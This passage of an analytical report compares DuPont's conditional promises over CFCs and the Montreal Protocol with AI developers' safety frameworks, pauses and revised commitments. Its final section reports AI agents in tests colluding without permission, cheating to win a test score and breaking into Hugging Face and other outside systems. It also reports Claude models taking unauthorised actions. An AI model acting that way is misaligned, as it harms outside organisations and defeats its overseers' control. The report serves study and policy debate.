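- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again.

Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. But this was a prediction from chemistry and a computer model. Nobody had measured any loss, and ozone varies so much naturally that a small decline would have been hard to see.

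### A promise without a judge

In an advertisement in the New York Times on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith, 1998) also quotes DuPont's firmer promise to Congress that it would stop if "credible scientific data" showed that any CFC could not be used "without a threat to health".

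This was an early but vague if-then commitment. DuPont did not say who would judge the evidence, how much ozone had to disappear, whether a forecast would count or only a measured loss, or how quickly production would end. The two versions also set different standards, since a threat to health is easier to show than a hazard that ozone loss has already caused. Smith argues that DuPont should have published objective standards of proof in advance and stood by them.

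The people who made the promise may have felt sure that the evidence would never arrive and that they were giving up nothing by promising to act on it. *Du Pont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, a campaign group's paper, cites a trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish" about two weeks after the advertisement.

DuPont did help look for the evidence, though. It and other producers put several million dollars into academic research on the question that mattered, which was whether CFCs reached the stratosphere and what they did there. The tobacco companies had mostly paid for research on other questions.

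Meanwhile DuPont asked governments to wait. Richard Ward, a DuPont scientist, made the case at an industry meeting in 1976. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, he calculated that delaying a decision until 1978 would deplete the ozone layer by at most an extra 0.5%. American aerosols alone would account for just over 0.1%, which he compared to moving about eight miles closer to the equator. If the models were right, this was a fair argument for one two-year delay, but anyone could repeat it in 1978 and 1980, and the losses would add up.

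### The aerosol ban and the cost of going first

Customers began abandoning CFCs before the government restricted them. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other large brands followed. The EPA banned most aerosol uses in 1978. American consumption of CFCs fell by half, and Smith reports that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business.

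Most European governments did not copy the ban, so Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on supplying aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe put American producers' loss at an estimated 20% of the world market. American factories could make far more CFCs than anyone wanted to buy, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont learned from the ban that a rule applying only to American companies could send business to foreign competitors.

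DuPont had another reason to worry in 1980. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and the EPA proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols. DuPont did not treat this forecast as the evidence it had promised to act on. Instead, it helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, and argued that any further rules should be international.

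In 1982 and 1983 the academy's forecasts of eventual ozone loss fell much lower, to 2 to 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Smith says it spent $3 to 4 million a year on this research in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a much higher figure, about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, but also says DuPont had to revive the programme in 1986. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available.

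The falling estimates are the best defence of DuPont's refusal to act on a forecast. If DuPont's pledge had set a predicted ozone loss of 10% as the trigger, the company would have had to stop around 1980, two years before the forecast dropped well below that level. But waiting for a measured loss was also risky, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, some for more than a century. By the time anyone could measure the damage, much more would already be on the way.

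### The ozone hole

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, writes that the scientists had hesitated to publish such an implausible result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their software rejected readings so far below what models predicted. Benedick, the chief American negotiator on the treaty, also recalls that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic work that year, for what he considered political reasons. The American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead.

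No model had predicted anything like the hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 parts per billion before it visibly affected ozone. Nobody had known about this threshold, and DuPont's policy of waiting for measured harm could not have given warning of it. Even so, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and they argued about it for two more years.

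### DuPont changes its position

By 1986, demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost aerosol sales, and producers expected it to keep growing. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. They ran models like those in a recent international assessment and found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed.

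The Alliance announced in September that it would accept international limits, and DuPont followed that month with a position statement calling it "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions while research continued. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions and pointed out that global measurements showed no lasting change in ozone over 20 years. The statement did not mention the Antarctic hole. DuPont explained its new position by saying that production was growing again and that scientists would need many more years to say how much growth was safe.

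DuPont added that only joint action by governments would work, because of "trade and economic equity questions." It also said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

Steed and the Alliance's director expected strict American regulation unless industry acted. EPA officials were already talking about an 85% cut in production. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), a list for a White House council that March, took EPA regulation for granted and asked whether enough countries would have signed a treaty by the time it came. DuPont therefore had reason to fear a repeat of 1978, with tough rules at home and none for its European competitors. An international limit would be milder and would bind everyone.

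A company can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals and still argue for a weak one. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, rather than the EPA's ten. But when some Reagan officials tried to undermine the treaty, claiming among other things that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem, Benedick noticed that American industry stayed out of their campaign. Companies that secretly hoped for no treaty would have had a good opportunity to join it.

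### Why staying out of the treaty stopped paying

The European Community was the main opponent of strong controls. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Governments nonetheless signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

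On its own, this would have rewarded countries for staying out. A country with no limits could have kept using cheap CFCs, attracted factories from countries that had joined, and sold refrigerators back to them. The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing listed products that contained CFCs. They also agreed to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards.

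Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country $40 million, and the country earns $10 million from selling refrigerators to each of ten trading partners. Leaving aside the benefit to the ozone layer, without trade restrictions the country saves $40 million by staying out of the treaty, however many partners join. With trade restrictions, a country that stays out loses $10 million in sales for each partner that joins, so once five have joined, it is cheaper to join too. The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does better to join if enough others do.

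The treaty also gave countries some of the assurance they needed that others would join. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to cut its use while most of the market stayed outside the treaty. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. They used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast, and in 1990 the richer countries agreed to a fund to help them switch.

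The restrictions meant that producers could not escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support had depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

### Three weeks in March 1988

On the day governments signed the protocol, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole. As it entered, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine destroys ozone, so this was strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The next spring, DuPont had to decide whether its condition had been met.

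| Date in 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Three senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge |
| 4 March | Heckert repeated the pledge but said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts |
| 15 March | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter |
| 24 March | DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely |

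The panel found ozone losses over places where hundreds of millions of people lived, sooner than the models had predicted. As the panel's only member from industry, McFarland may have known roughly what it would report when Heckert wrote to the senators, though he may not have been free to tell Heckert. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all CFC production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week.

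One DuPont executive later testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. This could well be true, because the company had been preparing to replace CFCs since 1986. But the vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont hesitated, a rival would announce its withdrawal first and take the credit. Managers also knew that the panel's report would soon bring stricter rules.

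DuPont at first set no date for stopping (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). In 1991, after worse findings about the ozone layer, it brought its deadline forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A few months later, President George H. W. Bush ordered American production to stop by the end of 1995 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Speeds Plan to Avert Ozone Harm*, 1992).

Smith thinks DuPont broke its promise to stop making CFCs, because it was still making them in 1995. DuPont answered that governments had asked it to keep supplying people whose equipment needed CFCs, and that it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986. Both are right about the facts. DuPont left the business, but it had not said in its pledge that it would wait more than seven years for substitutes.

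### Evidence, regulation or profit?

DuPont said that it followed the science, and its actions in March 1988 are the strongest support for this in its record. The company reversed a written refusal within three weeks, and the main thing that had changed was the evidence. It also went further than the treaty, which required only a 50% cut. Its earlier actions fit the claim less well. In 1980 it fought regulation despite a forecast of heavy ozone losses, and in 1986 it changed its position without claiming that scientists had shown any harm.

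DuPont's wish to bind its rivals better explains what it did in 1986. It had asked for national or international rules instead of state ones as early as 1976, and the aerosol ban had then shown it how costly American rules alone could be. The EPA had also threatened to regulate in 1980, but no treaty covering the Europeans was in prospect then. By 1986, negotiations for one were about to start.

The prospect of profit from substitutes gave DuPont a reason to accept regulation once it looked likely, but not to stop on its own, because substitutes could make money only if governments took CFCs off the market. Profit is nonetheless the most popular cynical explanation for DuPont's behavior. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them, and European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough. But DuPont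 had identified possible substitutes by 1980 and dropped them, and Smith finds that its spending on them stayed low until after the treaty. Falkner reports that it spent more than $30 million on them in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning at all, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes because they damaged ozone too. DuPont had taken a commercial risk, but a small one, because CFC sales of about $600 million a year were only 2% of the company's total.

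The three explanations depend on one another. Evidence made regulation likely, and the prospect of rules for everyone made substitutes worth developing. By 1988, the rules and the work on substitutes had made it cheap for DuPont to act on stronger evidence. Nobody can know what DuPont would have done if the Trends Panel had reported before there was a treaty, but DuPont's response to the 1980 forecast gives reason to doubt that it would have stopped alone.

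### What AI shares with CFCs

A few large companies lead AI development, as a few led CFC production, so an agreement would need few signatories. In both cases, the worst harm would cross borders, and a company that held back alone could lose business. The Montreal Protocol is also encouraging because governments signed it before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. Governments acted on a forecast of ozone loss, the alarming discovery of the hole, and a judgement that waiting was too risky.

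AI has no equivalent of the chemicals that replaced CFCs. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and hair spray that went on dry, and another chemical could provide these while carrying less chlorine to the stratosphere. With AI, customers are often paying for the dangerous ability itself, such as finding weaknesses in software. Developers could sell less capable or more closely controlled systems, but their customers would notice the difference, while a refrigerator's owner would not notice a new coolant. AI is also the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas DuPont could have lost every CFC sale and still been a very large company.

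There is also no agreed way to measure harm from AI. Scientists disputed what had caused the ozone hole, but they agreed on how to measure ozone, so a decline meant the same thing in different countries. This let the treaty's members use regular scientific assessments to tighten it, and they eventually expanded its controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Tests of AI systems have no comparable unit, so an AI developer that promised to stop if "reputable evidence" of danger appeared would leave even more room for argument than DuPont did.

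### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? Scientists published the theory in 1974, and DuPont's own scientists expected significant losses from growing production by 1986. The Trends Panel showed in March 1988 that losses had already begun over populated regions.
2. How legible was the evidence? The theory depended on models whose forecasts kept changing. Anyone could understand the ozone hole, and the measurements of 1987 and 1988 left little doubt about the cause.
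3. Who bore the harm? Everyone, including people who had never used CFCs, mostly in later decades.
4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? Its CFC sales, which rivals could have taken over. For DuPont these were a small and barely profitable part of the company.
5. What did the firms do? DuPont promised to act on good evidence, lobbied for delay and dropped its research on substitutes. It then supported an international limit and finally announced a phase-out.
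6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? The threat of American regulation and the chance to bind rivals brought DuPont round to a treaty after 12 years. New measurements persuaded it to give up CFCs altogether two years later, and it took most of another eight to do so.

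## AI developers' written commitments to act on evidence

AI developers have made much more detailed promises to act on evidence than DuPont did. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, a document that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since, and some governments now require them by law.

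### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. Each one has four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous.
2. A test of whether a model has that ability.
3. A required safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model.
4. A promise not to proceed without the safeguard.

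OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. It counts a model as High if the model can build working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy break-in. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

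Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security meant to stop criminals from stealing the model. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer).

### Why a developer might decide in advance

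A developer that waits for a worrying test result before deciding how to respond may already have a launch date, impatient customers and a rival that could launch first, all of which are reasons to interpret the result generously. It would be under less pressure if it wrote a rule for its response a year earlier, which was also Grace's argument for agreeing on thresholds in advance.

Deciding early also leaves time to build the safeguard. If building it takes ten weeks, a developer that starts when its model reaches the threshold has to delay the release by ten weeks, while one that started eight weeks earlier delays it by only two.

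Anthropic (2026) explains that it also hoped rivals would copy its policy, and that at each threshold it could use the evidence it had gathered to persuade other companies and governments to act.

But a promise doesn't remove competitive pressure. In the simple race model, when the risk of catastrophe is 30%, a firm whose rival is racing gets a payoff 35 higher if it races too. A promise to pause would change its choice only if breaking the promise reduced that payoff by more than 35 through lost staff, customers or reputation. A developer that can rewrite its promise may be able to avoid that loss.

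### Who judges, and who can change the rules

Developers mostly judge their own models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy decide whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some directors, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

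Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, though passing didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because better models become available before such long trials finish.

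What a developer has to do when it isn't sure therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a model was well below the threshold, which is the reverse of the Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline.

OpenAI left more room for interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it was so vague about how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how it would respond to a model rated Critical.

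Developers can change a threshold as their models get close to it. Anthropic originally treated a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. In October 2024 it decided that this ability did not justify ASL-3 and made it a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, about a week before it first used ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

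Some of these changes were probably sensible. Anthropic, for example, extended the interval between tests of its models from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. But when a company writes the rules for releases it benefits from, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a rule to fix a flaw or to suit itself.

### The first safeguards

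Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing the safeguards while Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its newest model, was still below the threshold. They were ready when Claude Opus 4 went on sale, and Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable. On the scale of responses, this was a safeguard on a release, with no known delay.

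OpenAI handled biology in much the same way. It outlined its preparations in June 2025, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High, although it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Both decisions led to safeguards on a release, and neither is known to have caused a delay.

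In all three cases doubt was enough for the developers to act, whereas Ethyl and DuPont had insisted on proof of harm. The low cost of the safeguards also helped. Hardly any customers want help with a biological weapon, so a good filter costs a developer few sales. Cybersecurity filters cause more trouble because people who defend networks often ask the same questions as people who attack them.

Anthropic had more trouble with a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a detailed report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic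 replaced the whole policy.

### The August pause of work on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limited network access. Work that met the requirements continued.

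Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is twice the overhead that Leike had thought might be prohibitive, but it applied to OpenAI's own training and testing, where customers would not notice it directly.

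The pause delayed some of the work by at least 11 days. OpenAI has not published how long each job stopped. OpenAI was also holding back training because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, much faster than any company in the older cases. But it had not decided in advance what a Critical model would require, so it had to decide when a valuable model was already in testing. This gave it a strong commercial incentive to choose requirements it could meet quickly. The attack on Hugging Face was a reason to be strict, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without it.

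### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model built an attack that, when someone opened a web page, escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. In another test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

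Releasing Astra didn't break OpenAI's framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

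Customers noticed these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer could lose business to rivals that had no such checks.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release and attached a safeguard to it. The company wrote that it had held back parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it had not announced an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The first customers got the model 27 days after the August warning. OpenAI invited government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but it set the requirements itself and decided that the model had met them.

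### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025 OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival behaved badly. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
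- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. There is a reasonable case for the clause. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still drive away customers.

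However, the clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers' safeguards stop 99%, 90% and 60% of attempts at misuse. If the two more careful developers had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 60%, arguing that criminals would use the third developer's model anyway. The condition about overall risk would do little to prevent this, because each reduction looks harmless once a worse model is available.

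The requirement to announce any adjustment is useful because a company under pressure might otherwise loosen its rules quietly. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

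Anthropic's main reason was the collective-action problem. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is the objection that evidence may slow only cautious developers. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

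In announcing the change, Anthropic gave three further explanations:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so its own uncertainty made a weak public case for action by the whole industry.
- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

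Of these explanations, the ambiguity of the thresholds is the most relevant to whether evidence can change what competitors do. Anthropic had planned to use what it found at each threshold to persuade other developers. It found enough evidence to justify safeguards on its own products, but that evidence was not clear enough to persuade its rivals.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and letting less careful rivals get ahead. Anthropic dropped the pledge before any evidence had tested it, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

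Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, and it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

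A player in an assurance game would adopt much the same rule. But Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, so its promise to match its rivals' restraint may never take effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

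Karnofsky has a point about rules written years before anyone knows which safeguards will work. But voluntary promises depend heavily on a company's reputation for keeping them, and rivals will give less weight to Anthropic's next promise now that it has withdrawn this one. The new policy does require Anthropic to disclose more. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

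Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was appropriate, though the clarification does not require it to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

### Changes since October 2026

The new system of public goals has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. On the scale of responses, the automated system counts as more safety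 spending and the promised framework as a statement.

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares started trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, a delay of about 42 days, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays costly but said that no particular safety risk had caused the change to the training schedule.

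This was a real delay, and no threshold had required it. It also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February, since the company was evidently able to slow down for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. A pause with no end date would set it back far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added a promise about as vague as DuPont's, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

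On the same day, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards.

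OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes OpenAI calling perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A shared number could reduce the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, and would give AI something closer to the common measurements that helped the ozone treaty. But perplexity measures ability, not danger, so developers could agree that a model had reached a limit and still disagree about whether its safeguards were good enough.

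Both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, which would make the companies less dependent on their own judgement. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators were not getting all the access they had been promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. He also doubted that risk reports and audits would constrain the companies. A developer has good reason to keep its methods from rivals, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it is following its own rules.

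### Why safeguards came more easily than halts

| Date | What the developer concluded | Response | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3 | Safeguards on a release | None |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might be High in biology | Safeguards on a release | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High in cybersecurity | Safeguards on a release | None |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, but this was hard to confirm | Statement | None |
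| August 2026 | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Partial delay | At least 11 days for some work |
| September 2026 | Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards on a release, after a delay | Unknown; release came 27 days after the August warning |

Evidence led developers to add safeguards to a release in four of these six decisions, but it never led to a halt. The lack of halts is not in itself a failure, because safety frameworks are meant to let a developer continue once it has suitable safeguards, and if the safeguards worked, there was no need to stop.

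Acting was also easier for the companies in these cases because they could see most of the thresholds coming, knew roughly what to build, and could afford it. None had to choose between pausing indefinitely and releasing a model it could not make safe. The record therefore gives good reason to expect a developer to pay for a safeguard it knows how to build. It provides little evidence of what a developer would do if no safeguard worked and a rival was a month behind, although Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop in that situation.

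The evidence comes from two companies over about 16 months, and they chose the tests and announced the results themselves. If a developer privately decided that a model was just below a threshold, the public might never learn how close it was. The two companies might also have added some of these safeguards without a framework, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, although Anthropic says its policy led it to develop stronger filters.

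### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? Developers' own staff learned of the dangerous abilities first, usually before release.
2. How legible was the evidence? Experts could follow a working attack on a browser. The biology tests were ambiguous even to the people who ran them.
3. Who bore the harm? The thresholds concern harm that would fall mostly on third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
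4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? Filters cost little. Monitoring, stricter security and delays cost much more, and an indefinite pause could have cost a developer its position.
5. What did the firms do? They added safeguards, often before they were sure these were necessary. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.
6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? Their own test results led them to add safeguards by the time of release, and to pause some work on Astra within a day. No test result has yet led either company to halt development.

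## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the training pauses that followed

Safety frameworks deal mostly with harm that a model might do, but in July 2026 the public learned that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had already broken into other organisations' computers. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside systems without authorisation. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to pause any work in response, but both did. Over the next few months, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training and held back a new flagship model. Anthropic stopped part of its testing and training, and later delayed its next model.

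### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had also got into four other unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

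OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and had meant to keep them inside a closed environment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack.

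The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring system to accept it. At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

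OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to a third-party test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the models it wasn't. Anthropic also faulted the models, which were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

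This was clearer evidence than most experiments provide. When researchers found that models would behave like malicious insiders, a sceptical executive could reply that the company in the experiment was fictional. Hugging Face was a real company, and it had detected the attack before it heard anything from OpenAI.

Whether the break-ins were a warning shot depends on how the term is defined. Hundreds of agents worked together, against their developer's wishes, to do something that harmed an outsider, but they were not trying to seize power and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-ins a major warning shot and possibly the last one there will be.

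### The warnings before July

OpenAI could have acted sooner. It dates the first unexpected communication between its agents to May, and its technical report also describes an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

This looks like the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to a fault because nothing terrible has come of it. But it may be that nobody with authority had seen the early signs, in which case they could not have got used to them. Outsiders have little evidence about this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the main account of the weeks when the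 company was missing the warnings is OpenAI's own.

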